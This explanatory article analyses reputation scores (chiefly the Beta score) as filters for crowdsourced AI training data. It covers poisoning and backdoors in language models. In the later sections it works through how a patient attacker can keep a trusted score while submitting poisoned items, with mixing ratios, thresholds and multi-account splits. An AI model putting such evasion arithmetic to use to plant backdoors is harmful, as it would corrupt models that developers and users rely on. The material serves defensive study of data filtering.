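# Contributor reputation scores as a filter for crowdsourced training data

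## Who contributes training data, and how bad data gets in

A contributor reputation score is a number that summarizes how a source's past contributions of training data, the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, fared when checked. The source may be a person, an account, a company or a website. A developer can use the score to decide whether to include new data from that source in the training set, and how much weight to give it. Both the idea and the usual formula, the Beta reputation score, come from online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers had never met. The formula uses counts of good and bad feedback to estimate the share of a contributor's items that are good. Feedback is any judgement of a past contribution as good or bad, whether from a reviewer, a buyer, a test question, other contributors or an automatic check.

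Developers have reason to filter contributors by reputation, because most training sets are largely the work of strangers. Some are careless and a few may be hostile. A reputation score might keep both out before training starts, but it might fail against someone who behaves well only until their score is high.

### Where the data comes from

Paid labelling platforms hire freelancers by the task. One of the largest is Outlier, run by the US company Scale AI. The European privacy group noyb filed complaints against the company in October 2026. According to its statement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, more than 900,000 freelancers work on Outlier, writing prompts for chatbots and ranking the answers. Each contributor account is supposed to belong to one person. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, new workers give a name, address,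 phone number, identity document and tax details before they get any tasks. noyb also objects to a biometric check, and EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* reports that the complaints allege repeated identity checks. Scale says it discloses its practices and asks for consent.

The person behind an account can change. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people sell, rent and share verified accounts. Workers in Kenya told them they did tasks on Canadian and Italian accounts, in one case for half the pay. One seller asked 70 dollars for a European account, then 30 more, then another 50, and never handed it over. Such scams are common, so asking prices are a poor guide to what a working account costs. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it deactivates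 suspicious accounts. It seems to catch some, since a man who managed a team of such workers complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. But a good score earned by an account's seller is no evidence that the buyer does good work. Some labellers also keep several accounts in case one is suspended, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. Security researchers call accounts Sybil accounts when one party secretly runs many of them.

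To an AI developer, a platform like Outlier is a vendor. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists it with Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen between highly qualified professionals and companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report that follows one writer. She interviewed with an AI, then signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software, but nobody told her whose model she was training.

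A developer who buys data from a vendor can score the vendor, which has a legal identity and a business to lose, or the individual workers, if the vendor passes on their identifiers. A vendor's score averages over thousands of people, so one hostile worker would hardly change it. Vendors also acquire informal reputations. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli relays a TechCrunch report that Meta found Scale AI's data below the promised standard and turned to Mercor and Surge.

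Volunteer projects require much less of their contributors. Mozilla's Common Voice collects recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Other volunteers vote on whether each recording matches the text, and a clip needs a yes from two separate users to get into the dataset, according to Mozilla's text for the site. The June 2026 release added 598 hours of scripted speech. About a quarter of the scripted recordings still need validation, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*.

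*Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0*, from Mozilla Data Collective, describes files that list the votes for and against each clip and a scrambled contributor identifier. A reputation score could apparently be computed from these fields, but it would be unreliable because the identifier may not stay with one person. Mozilla doesn't require an account to record or validate clips, and a reply in the forum thread *Mozilla Common Voice Speakers ID* warns that a speaker who is not logged in may easily have a different identifier for each recording. A volunteer with a bad record could therefore escape it by staying logged out. In *Limited validation rights for contributors in CV website needed?*, Özden (2022) named two deal-breakers for a proposal to restrict who may validate clips: people could contribute without registering, and the database kept no statistics on user behaviour.

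Users of a finished product also contribute training data, often without realising it. A company that runs a chatbot can keep its users' conversations and train the next version on them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, call this the hosted-interaction setting and point to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of user chats. The company can recognise a paying subscriber from month to month more easily than a visitor to a chat window that needs no login.

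On a data market or exchange, an organisation offers a finished dataset to anyone who wants it. For example, the Open Home Foundation, which looks after open-source projects including speech software, released 23 speech datasets through Mozilla Data Collective (*Open Home Foundation TTS Datasets on Mozilla Data Collective*). Each contains a single speaker reading from a script, and the licence permits any use. A reputation score would most naturally apply to the foundation, whose name is public and stable, although users of the data may never be able to identify the individual speakers.

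Finally, training data comes from the web. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically train on huge collections of public web pages (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Developers also build smaller datasets from particular sites. For example, LIMA, a dataset for fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a general model to a task), includes questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The contributor is then the website or, on a forum, the pseudonymous member who wrote the post. None of them applied to contribute training data, so none passed a sign-up check. A domain name can last for decades, but its owner can change, and anyone can write on an open site. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of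 the public datasets that developers use.

### Labels and content

Some contributors supply labels, which are judgements about existing material, such as a vote on a recording or a ranking of two answers. Others supply the content itself, such as recordings, questions or answers. Many people do both. The writer in 凤凰网's report began by composing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer, and on her next project she graded strangers' chats with a bot. Contributors also sometimes submit content they didn't create. Eastern Eye reports that several Outlier workers described scraping Facebook and Instagram for assignments.

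Labels are much easier to check than written content. A platform can give one item to several people and compare their answers, or slip in a gold item, a task with a known answer. Two people who write an essay on the same question will write different essays, and somebody has to read both. A little content can be tested automatically, such as a program, which either runs or fails. As 凤凰网 points out, no such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, and AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write grading standards to fill the gap. A writer's reputation score therefore often rests on much less feedback than a labeller's can, because each piece of feedback costs more.

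What a hostile contributor can do also depends on whether they control the examples, the labels, or both. Someone who controls the labels can give wrong ones. NIST calls an attack clean-label when the adversary controls the examples but someone else assigns the labels. Malware detection works this way, since anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus tools label it. Furukawa and Oprea make a similar distinction for chat data. A person who submits transcripts directly can write both the questions and the answers, while a chatbot user writes only the questions and the company's own model generates the answers.

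### Careless data and poisoned data

Low-quality data is wrong, careless or machine-generated filler, submitted without any intent to steer the model. It is common because it saves contributors time. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that labellers swap tips on getting AI models to do their tasks, and one Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that many people lose their accounts over poor work. Inspection usually reveals this kind of data, because the people who submit it are trying to get paid and most put little effort into disguising it.

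Poisoning means contributing data in order to change what the trained model does. The attacker may want to make the model worse on everything. In an early demonstration that NIST recounts, researchers filled "spam" training emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. The attacker may instead want a targeted error, which changes the model's output only on a few chosen inputs, or a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the trigger can be a small patch in a picture or, in text, a particular word, sentence or writing style.

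General damage is easier to detect than a backdoor. It lowers the ordinary accuracy figures, so a developer usually notices it, if only after training. A backdoored model can pass the same tests because the testers do not know the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* assumes an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor while preserving the model's normal behaviour and abilities. The paper also identifies outside contractors as a likely route for bad data, since developers often get fine-tuning data from them and adversaries could infiltrate them.

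A poisoned item does not have to contain an error. Furukawa and Oprea study an attacker who wants the finished model to reveal questions that other people contributed, an aim outside the usual three. The attacker submits an ordinary mathematics question with its answer, then a second exchange in which a user asks for a question about a topic such as linear algebra and the reply is that same question. Both exchanges are accurate and look harmless, so a reviewer who checked only for correctness would have no reason to reject either.

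Few real-world poisoning attacks have been documented, and NIST describes three. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, somebody submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from whatever they received, which suggests that the attackers did not need a good record as contributors. These cases are evidence that people try to poison models, but they do not show how attackers would behave if a reputation score were used to filter their data.

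### Judging the source as well as the item

A sample-level filter judges each item by its content, not its sender, and works when bad items look bad. The case for scoring contributors starts with ambiguous items. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026), a proposal for weighting training data by its source, uses the example of pictures in which somebody has swapped the label "cat" for "dog", or "deer" for "horse". One such swap looks like an honest mistake over a blurry photograph, but two hundred from the same contributor look deliberate.

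Suppose reviewers mark 5% of a careful contributor's items as bad, and 20% of a careless contributor's. A single bad mark doesn't prove that a contributor is careless, because careful people get them too. After 100 items, however, the careful contributor will have about 5 bad marks and the careless one about 20. If the developer rejects everyone with 12 or more, it will reject fewer than one in 200 careful contributors and keep only about one in 80 careless ones.

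Excluding a good contributor or item is a false alarm, and admitting a bad one is a missed detection. A stricter rule causes more false alarms and fewer missed detections. With reputation scores, the rule is an admission threshold, and data from contributors who score below it stays out of the training set. Newcomers are hard to judge under any such rule because they have no record. Zahn and colleagues start them on a deliberately cautious default.

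Pooling checks across a contributor's items can only magnify a difference that the individual checks already detect. A hostile contributor might send 98 careful items and two poisoned ones, and write the poisoned ones so well that reviewers mark them bad no more often than honest work. This contributor would be expected to get 5 bad marks, the same as the careful contributor, and another thousand items on the same pattern would not separate the two.

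Filtering by reputation also assumes that past behaviour predicts the next contribution. This is plausible for careless contributors, because skill and habits change slowly, but hostile contributors can change their behaviour on purpose. An attacker can earn a good score by contributing honestly before or while submitting poisoned data, or can buy an account that is already trusted. Reputation scores could then make the attack more effective, if developers inspect trusted contributors' data less or give it more weight.

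Whether a reputation score can stop a patient attacker depends on three quantities. The first is the detection rate, which is the share of poisoned items that feedback marks as bad. If this is no higher than the rate for honest items, the score cannot separate attackers from honest contributors. The second is the number of bad items needed to do harm, because an attacker who needs only a handful may finish before the score changes. The third is the amount of honest work, money or forged papers needed to get a trusted account, which limits how many lost accounts the attacker can replace.

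## How a Beta score is calculated and used as a filter

The simplest reputation score is a total. eBay's early system added up the ratings of +1, 0 or −1 that a trader had received over six months. Xiong and Liu point out in *PeerTrust*, a paper on trust in online trading communities, that such a total rewards volume. It keeps rising even for a seller who cheats in every fourth sale. After 40 sales, 30 honest and ten fraudulent, that seller has 20 points, while a newer seller with ten honest sales has ten. The Beta score ranks the newer seller higher because it estimates the share of a seller's sales that are honest.

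Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from two counts, r good reports and s bad ones. For training data, r would be the number of a contributor's items that feedback marked good. The unknown is p, the probability that the next report will be good. Before any reports arrive, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each good report multiplies the plausibility of a value p by p, and each bad report multiplies it by 1 − p. After all the reports, the plausibility of p is therefore proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s. This curve is the Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its average is the score:

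score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A contributor with no reports scores 1/2. Seven good reports and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail call this the most likely value, but it is the average of the curve, and the most likely value is the peak, at 7/8. The average is lower because the formula works as if everybody began with one good and one bad report. These imaginary reports matter less as real ones accumulate. The cheating seller scores 31/42, or 0.74, and the honest one 11/12, or 0.92.

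Reports from several people can be combined just by adding their r and s counts, as long as the reports are independent and none is counted twice. If two developers buy from the same vendor and both rely on the same audit, adding their verdicts counts one judgement twice.

A half-satisfied reviewer can add 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s. In *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, Jøsang and Haller extend the method to any number of grades and keep a separate count for each, because five ratings at the bottom of the scale and five at the top have the same average as ten in the middle. A developer would want to distinguish between contributors with these ratings, since half of the first contributor's work may be useful.

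### Whose reports count, and for how much

In a marketplace, the people who rate a trader are traders themselves, with records of their own. Jøsang and Ismail use those records to discount what each person reports. They split a reporter's record of R good and S bad reports into belief, R / (R + S + 2), disbelief, S / (R + S + 2), and uncertainty, 2 / (R + S + 2), which add up to 1. They then multiply the reporter's verdict by the belief part and treat the rest as uncertainty about the person under review. If the reporter files g good and b bad reports, the good ones count as

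2Rg / [(S + 2)(g + b + 2) + 2R]

and the bad ones follow the same formula with b in place of g on the top line. One good report from somebody with 1,000 good reports and no bad ones counts as 0.997. From a reporter with five good reports it counts as 0.63, and from one with three it counts as 0.5. Three good and three bad reports reduce it to 0.29. A reporter with no record counts for nothing.

The result also depends on whether the operator discounts reports one at a time or in bulk. Suppose a reporter who has received three good reports praises the same contributor 100 times. The praise adds 50 good reports if each report is discounted separately, as in Jøsang and Ismail's worked example. In bulk it adds 2.9, and no amount of praise from that reporter could add more than 3. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, list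 flooding, a burst of ratings from one source, among the problems the Beta system handles badly. Their own method limits how many ratings it considers from each reporter in a given period.

Zhang and colleagues also use a variant of the discount that replaces the belief with the reporter's average score. Someone with no record has an average of 0.5, so their single good report counts as 0.4 instead of zero. With one report each, a hundred new Sybil accounts could add the equivalent of 40 good reports to an ally's record under this version, and none under the original.

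Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Whitby and co-authors, is to exclude reporters whose ratings are far from a contributor's overall score. Each reporter's ratings of the contributor define a Beta curve, and the filter discards those ratings if the overall score falls in the outermost 1% at either end of the curve. This works only while most ratings are fair, because when most are unfair, the honest reporters are the outliers.

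Jøsang and Ismail also let reports be weighted by the value of the transaction, so that a seller cannot use many small sales to build a reputation for large ones. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and praising each other. Training data has no obvious equivalent of a sale price. A platform could weight reports by what it paid for each item, but a poisoned item can be as short and cheap as any other.

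Xiong and Liu also point out that a trader who provides excellent service may still lie about competitors. A platform whose contributors review each other should therefore score their reviewing separately from their own submissions. Xiong and Liu's system, PeerTrust, scores a trader by averaging customers' satisfaction, weighted by each customer's credibility and, if the operator wishes, by the size or type of transaction. Credibility can be the customer's own trust score or the similarity between the customer's past ratings and those of the person requesting the score. The similarity measure helps against cliques because their members praise each other and criticise everyone else, so their ratings differ from an outsider's.

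EigenTrust extends the weighting of reporters. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina describe it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for file-sharing networks with no central authority, where users rate each other's files. Each user scores every other user by subtracting bad downloads from good ones, replaces negative scores with zero, and divides each score by the total so that the scores add up to 1. The algorithm then weights each user's scores by that user's own standing, recalculates everybody's standing, and repeats until the standings converge. A clique could still inflate its members' standing, so every round also gives some trust to a few users whom the operator trusts in advance. Kamvar and colleagues call these users essential and warn that none of them may belong to a malicious group.

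EigenTrust might suit a project in which volunteers check each other's work, but its scores are a poor basis for an admission threshold because they are only relative. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two users with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre, and that the opinions used to compute the scores do not distinguish a stranger from someone with a bad record. A Beta score of 0.9, by contrast, means the same thing regardless of who else is on the platform.

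### Old reports

The Beta formula assumes that p never changes. Contributors do change, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Each time a report arrives, the operator updates both counts:

new r = λ × old r + good part of the new report

new s = λ × old s + bad part of the new report

The operator needs to store only the two running counts. With λ = 1 every report keeps its full weight, and with λ = 0 only the latest report affects the score.

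ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, work through a case with λ = 0.5. After five good reports, the score is about 0.75, compared with 0.86 without forgetting. One bad report then lowers it to just under 0.5, while the score without forgetting falls only to 0.75. A factor of 0.5 is extreme, but milder values also make a large difference. If a contributor gets 25 good reports and then only bad ones, the score falls below one half after seven bad reports with λ = 0.9, compared with 26 without forgetting.

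Forgetting also limits how much evidence a score can reflect. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to at most 1 / (1 − λ), so with λ = 0.9 a contributor never has more than ten reports' worth of evidence, and even a perfect record scores no higher than 11/12. ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from earlier work, λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of reports over which behaviour stays stable. They add that nobody has said how to estimate m. Bad reports fade as good ones do, so an attacker can wait for them to lose their weight.

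Jøsang and Haller apply the factor once per time period, even if no reports have arrived, so an idle account's score drifts back towards a newcomer's. This seems the better choice for a training-data platform, since an account that has been inactive for a year may have changed hands.

### Thin records and newcomers

Two contributors can have the same score based on very different amounts of evidence. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, compare one good outcome out of two with 100 out of 200. Both give a score of 0.5, but the middle 90% of the Beta curve runs from 0.14 to 0.86 after two outcomes and from 0.44 to 0.56 after 200.

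A system can therefore store the uncertainty alongside the score. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, measures uncertainty as 2 / (r + s + 2), which is 1 for a newcomer and about 0.01 after 200 reports. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) describes a similar measure for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and submit model updates instead of the data. It also keeps a separate score for each field, so a participant can have 0.85 for images and 0.42 for text.

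The simplest way for an admission filter to allow for uncertainty is to apply the threshold to the 5% lower bound, the value that p exceeds with 95% probability. After n acceptances and no rejections, this bound equals 0.05 raised to the power 1 / (n + 1). A newcomer whose first 20 items were all accepted has an average of 0.955 but a lower bound of 0.867. If the threshold is 0.9, the average reaches it after eight straight acceptances and the lower bound after 28.

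A single rejection raises the requirement from 28 acceptances to 44. Most good newcomers will have at least one rejection before they reach 28 acceptances, because a contributor whose work passes 95% of the time has slightly less than a one in four chance of starting with 28 acceptances in a row. The rule slows new hostile accounts by the same amount, so an attacker who wants to get ten of them over the threshold must first get at least 280 items accepted. It does not stop an attacker who has already built up the required record.

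The rule also gives some contributors a reason to open a new account. Someone with one rejection and fewer than 16 acceptances would reach the threshold sooner that way, if new accounts are free. Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody can change identity. Prost, citing earlier work by Friedman and Resnick, notes that where new identities are easy to get, a system has to distrust newcomers until they prove themselves. This also disadvantages honest newcomers.

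Forgetting can make a threshold on the lower bound unreachable. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses a forgetting factor λ of 0.95, which caps the evidence at 20 reports. In Jøsang and Ismail's formula, the lower bound for a contributor with a perfect record would then never rise above 0.867, the value for 20 positive reports out of 20. For any contributor to pass a threshold of 0.9, λ must be at least about 0.964.

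Other designs treat newcomers differently. Jøsang and Haller suggest starting them at the community's average score, adjusted up or down to make entry easier or harder. On a platform where 92% of work passes, the unadjusted average would put newcomers above a threshold of 0.9 before they had done any work. Zahn and colleagues start newcomers at 0.30 to 0.50, compared with 0.70 to 0.90 for an established contributor with a good record. *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (2025) adds a confidence factor to a simulated data market, so the scores of providers with short histories fluctuate less.

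### Rejecting, down-weighting and auditing

The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) lists several decisions that a reputation score can automate, including how much weight to give each source when merging datasets and whom to admit to federated learning. A developer filtering training data can reject low-scoring contributors, give their data less weight, or send it to reviewers.

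Rejection removes all of a bad contributor's data. But if the score is wrong, the developer loses good data, and the score never recovers unless someone reviews the contributor's later work. Zahn and colleagues simulated the effect of inaccurate scores. They combined contributors' reputation and verification scores with the output of Krum, an automatic filter that favours items whose effect on the model resembles that of other items, and trained only on the top 70% of items. The main test used 178 records about wine, with 30% of the labels wrong. When the reputation and verification scores were random numbers, the model made 85% more errors than with Krum alone. Adding the scores made no difference to errors when their correlation with true quality was about 0.5, and cut errors by 40% when it was 0.7. The 0.5 threshold is a rough guide at best, since the scores were simulated and the dataset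 was tiny.

Filtering makes a model less accurate even when every contributor is honest. With no bad data, the filtered model had an error rate of 2.9%, compared with 1.9% for a model trained on all the data, because the filter had removed 30% of it.

The 85% loss came from multiplying the signals together. Adding them instead reduced the loss to about 5%. A more cautious version ignored reputation whenever it failed to correlate with Krum's results, and so did no worse than Krum. But reputation is most useful when the automatic filter cannot detect bad items. Reputation would not correlate with the filter's results in those cases either, so this safeguard could discard the reputation score when the developer most needs it.

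A gentler option is down-weighting. The developer might sample items in proportion to their contributors' scores, so that an item from a contributor with a score of 0.9 is three times as likely to appear as one from a contributor with 0.3. An honest contributor with an undeserved low score still has some influence, but so does a hostile one, who can make up for a weight of one third by sending three times as many items. Down-weighting is therefore a reasonable response to careless data, where the harm grows with the amount, but much weaker against an attack that needs only a few items.

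A developer can also use the score to decide whom to audit. Zhang and colleagues' simulated buyers use two thresholds, one for trusting a seller and a lower one for distrusting, and consider the sellers in between only if no trusted seller is available. A developer could accept data from contributors above the upper threshold, reject data from those below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. Wrongly scoring a contributor above the upper threshold is more serious than wrongly placing them in the middle, which only adds some reviewing time. Nobody reads a trusted contributor's items, so no feedback can bring the score down unless the developer checks some of them at random.

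Another reason those checks have to be random is that targeted checks bias the score. Suppose a contributor has sent 1,000 items, 50 of them bad, and auditors check the 100 most suspicious-looking ones and find 40 bad. The Beta score from this audit is 61/102, or 0.60, although 95% of the contributor's work is good. Auditors should still look for suspicious items, but only a random sample should count toward the score.

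### Where the feedback comes from

The score is calculated only from the reports, so it estimates the probability that the next report will be good. This equals the share of good items only if the reports are accurate. If reviewers pass all 200 of a contributor's items, the score is 201/202, or 0.995, even if four of them are poisoned. The harmless-looking mathematics exchanges that Furukawa and Oprea describe would raise their sender's score in the same way. No threshold, forgetting factor or lower bound can reveal poisoning that nobody reported, so the choice of feedback matters more than the formula.

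| Feedback | Cost | Delay | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer reviews | Almost nothing for the platform | Until buyers have used the data | Data that disappointed in use | Harm that buyers did not notice or kept quiet about |
| Gold items | One known answer each, reusable until it leaks | None | Carelessness, lack of skill | Bad work on all other items |
| Agreement with others | Several contributors per item | Until the others finish | Answers out of line with the majority | Errors that the majority shares |
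| Expert audit | The highest per item | Hours to weeks | Mistakes of fact and reasoning | Poison that reads like good work, and anything outside the sample |
| Automatic checks | Very little per item | Seconds | Broken code, copies, known patterns | Anything that no rule describes |
| Effect on a trained model | One or more training runs | Until training ends | Data that worsens test results | Behaviour that the tests do not trigger |

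Buyer reviews were the original input to the Beta score. Wu and Konstantinidis describe such feedback as subjective and often without a common standard. They also find that most reputation systems rate how a party behaves and overlook the quality of its data, so a vendor could earn an excellent score for prompt delivery. Jøsang and Ismail note that many people never leave feedback, and that negative feedback is especially hard to get. Prost gives fear of retaliation as one reason public ratings on eBay are overwhelmingly positive. For training data, a worse problem than any of these is that reviews come late, since a buyer who discovers a problem through use has probably already trained on the data.

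Gold items are fast and objective, but they work mainly for labels. They test whether a contributor can do the task, so a hostile contributor can usually pass. A system can instead infer reliability from contributors' agreement with each other, which requires no known answers or other outside check, but this penalises honest people whose data is unusual, such as speakers of a rare dialect. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) bases its scores entirely on agreement. An automatic filter accepts updates that are consistent with the consensus, and participants gain reputation when their updates are accepted. The system weights good and bad feedback unequally, so trust grows slowly and falls quickly.

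Expert audits can catch mistakes that the majority shares, but they are slow and expensive, and experts do not always know the answer. Prost points out that the truth of a scientific claim may stay unknown for years, by which time a model trained on the claim will be obsolete.

Automatic checks can cover every item, but their mistakes can be just as widespread. On a dataset of 20,000 records, Zahn and colleagues found that the error rate was 34.1% with Krum and 29.3% with no filter, because Krum misidentified outliers. Basing reputation scores on such checks would carry these mistakes into the contributors' scores.

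The most direct feedback on a contribution is its effect on a trained model. One method, Data Shapley, averages the change that a contribution makes when added to every possible combination of the others. An exact calculation takes about a million evaluations for 20 contributions and 10^15 for 50, so developers have to approximate it. Even an exact value reflects only the chosen metric, usually accuracy on a test set. Zahn and colleagues note that a poisoned item which happens to reduce the training error would receive a positive value. A backdoor would also go undetected on an ordinary test set.

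## What the arithmetic says about a patient attacker

Suppose a contributor has sent N items and reviewers have accepted all of them. The contributor then sends only poisoned items. Reviewers mark a share d of these as bad, which is the detection rate, and accept the rest. Every accepted item counts as a good report, even if it is poisoned. After m poisoned items, the Beta score is

score = [N + (1 − d)m + 1] / (N + m + 2)

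If the admission threshold is t, the score falls below it once

m > [N(1 − t) + 1 − 2t] / [d − (1 − t)]

This holds only if d is greater than 1 − t. Otherwise reviewers accept at least a share t of the poisoned items, so these items can never lower the score below t.

With 1,000 accepted items, a threshold of 0.9 and a detection rate of one half, the right-hand side is 99.2 / 0.4, or 248. The score therefore falls below the threshold at the 249th poisoned item, and by then reviewers have accepted about 124 of them. If the developer adds items to the training set before the verdicts arrive, all 249 are in it. The table gives the averages for other detection rates.

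| Detection rate | Poisoned items sent before the score falls below 0.9 | Poisoned items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 111 | 0 |
| 50% | 249 | about 124 |
| 30% | 497 | about 348 |
| 20% | 993 | about 794 |
| 15% | 1,985 | about 1,687 |
| 10% or less | No limit | No limit |

When reviewers catch every poisoned item, they stop the attack and the score adds nothing. When they catch 10% or less, the score never reacts. At rates in between, the score eventually shuts the attacker out, but only after a hundred or more poisoned items have got through. That may be too late, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in its experiments.

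At a detection rate of one half, every four extra honest items let the attacker send one more poisoned item. Mistakes in the honest work reduce the number of poisoned items the attacker can send. If reviewers reject 5% of the honest work, a record of 1,000 items includes 50 rejections, and the score falls below the threshold at the 124th poisoned item. Raising the threshold to 0.95 limits the attacker about as much as those mistakes do, but it would also exclude roughly half of the careful contributors whose rejection rate is 5%. Applying the threshold to the lower bound instead of the average makes less difference because a long record leaves little uncertainty, and the attacker could still send a little over 200 poisoned items.

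An attacker can also mix honest and poisoned items so that the score never crosses the threshold. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White (2010) analyse a con man who cheats whenever his score reaches a chosen level and then behaves well until it recovers. They prove that he can exploit a Beta-type score forever. For a level t, he needs t / (1 − t) good acts for each bad one, or nine at a level of 0.9, and he can work this out without knowing the system's settings. This assumes that his victim notices every bad act. If reviewers notice only half of the poisoned items and count the rest as good, four honest items per poisoned one are enough to hold the score at 0.9, so a fifth of the account's items can be poisoned.

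In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested such tactics in a simulated marketplace. Conditions favoured the reputation system, because buyers discovered every fraud within 14 days and reported it truthfully to everyone. Even so, against the Beta score, sellers who were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping a minimum ratio of honest sales, earned 126% of an honest seller's profit. Sellers who cheated at random earned 63%.

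Beta did withstand one patient tactic. Sellers who behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened a new account earned only 59% of an honest seller's profit. Kerr and Cohen attribute this to buyers having already found reliable sellers, whom they preferred to newcomers. An admission filter would not have this protection, because it accepts everyone above the threshold instead of choosing the best.

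In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller found in simulations that attackers clearly do better when reports of their actions take time to spread, because they can fit in extra bad actions before their reputation suffers. If verdicts on training data lag 200 items behind submissions, an attacker can send 200 more poisoned items after the one that should have closed the account.

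An attacker who mixes poisoned data with mostly clean data can still fail. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested this against FLTrust, a federated learning method that weights each participant's updates by a trust score. Malicious participants, whose data was mostly clean, had an average trust of 0.16 to 0.29, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for honest ones. FLTrust never excluded a malicious participant outright, yet the backdoor almost never worked until all ten participants were malicious. Unlike a reputation score, however, FLTrust computes trust afresh in every round, so nobody can draw on a good record.

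### Spreading the work over several accounts

With the same threshold of 0.9 and the same detection rate of one half, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned items accepted has to send about 500. A single account needs 2,008 accepted honest items to stay at the threshold while sending them. Ten accounts need 208 each, or 2,080 in total, and a hundred accounts need 28 each, or 2,800 in total.

Splitting the work among several accounts therefore takes slightly more honest effort under the plain Beta score, because every new account has to outweigh the imaginary bad report in the formula. But the accounts can build their records at the same time, and the attacker loses less when the platform closes one of them.

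Spreading the attack across a hundred accounts also hides the evidence. A single account would have 250 rejections among 2,508 items. A careful contributor with a 5% rejection rate would have about 125, and almost never more than 160, so anyone who examined the account's record would see that something was wrong, even though its score was still 0.9. Each of the hundred accounts would have only 33 items, with two or three rejections. More than a fifth of careful contributors would have at least three rejections after 33 items by chance.

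One response is to give less credit to accounts whose owners are hard to identify. *ReputationChain* (Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for companies in a supply chain, with one party controlling ten identities. In three simpler systems without this adjustment, the average score of the controlled identities was at least 8% above the honest average. With the full method it was 13% below, but about 98% of the controlled identities still ended up above the trust threshold. The method relies on somebody else to judge how well each identity has been verified, and it cannot detect that two accounts have the same owner.

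Kerr and Cohen found that when accounts cost nothing, sellers who always cheated and replaced each account after a while earned 229% of an honest seller's profit against Beta. Sellers who ran several kinds of attack in parallel earned 288%.

### Forgetting old reports

The simplest fix is to give old reports less weight over time. A forgetting factor of 0.98 caps the evidence at the equivalent of 50 reports, so a very long clean history gives a score of 51/52, or 0.98. Five bad reports in a row lower it to 0.89, below the threshold. Without forgetting, a contributor with 1,000 good reports would stay above the threshold after 110 bad ones. If reviewers catch only half of the poisoned items, an attacker who stops doing honest work can expect to send about ten poisoned items before losing access, compared with 249 without forgetting.

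After those five bad reports, however, seven good ones bring the score back above 0.9, if the platform still reviews the contributor's work. An attacker who mixes honest and poisoned items can continue indefinitely as long as reviewers reject no more than about 8% of the total. If reviewers catch half of the poisoned items, about one item in six can be poisoned, compared with one in five without forgetting. Out of 10,000 items, reviewers would accept more than 800 poisoned ones.

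Discounting older experience faster does not solve this. Salehi-Abari and White prove that the con man can also exploit FIRE, a trust model that gives recent experience more weight, although here he needs to know how fast it discounts older experience. In one set of simulations, faster discounting made the score fall further after each bad act, but fewer good acts were needed to restore it, 4.4 at the fastest setting compared with 7.8 at the slowest.

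Forgetting hurts honest contributors because their scores rest on fewer reports and fluctuate more. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, a contributor whose rejection rate is 5% would be below a threshold of 0.9 about 7% of the time. Without forgetting, this would almost never happen after 1,000 reports. Forgetting based on elapsed time causes a different problem, which affects people who contribute rarely. In Iftekhar and colleagues' simulation, scores drifted back to a neutral value over time, and 36% of honest newcomers ended up below the trust threshold. Slowing the drift for participants with more verified transactions reduced this to 17%.

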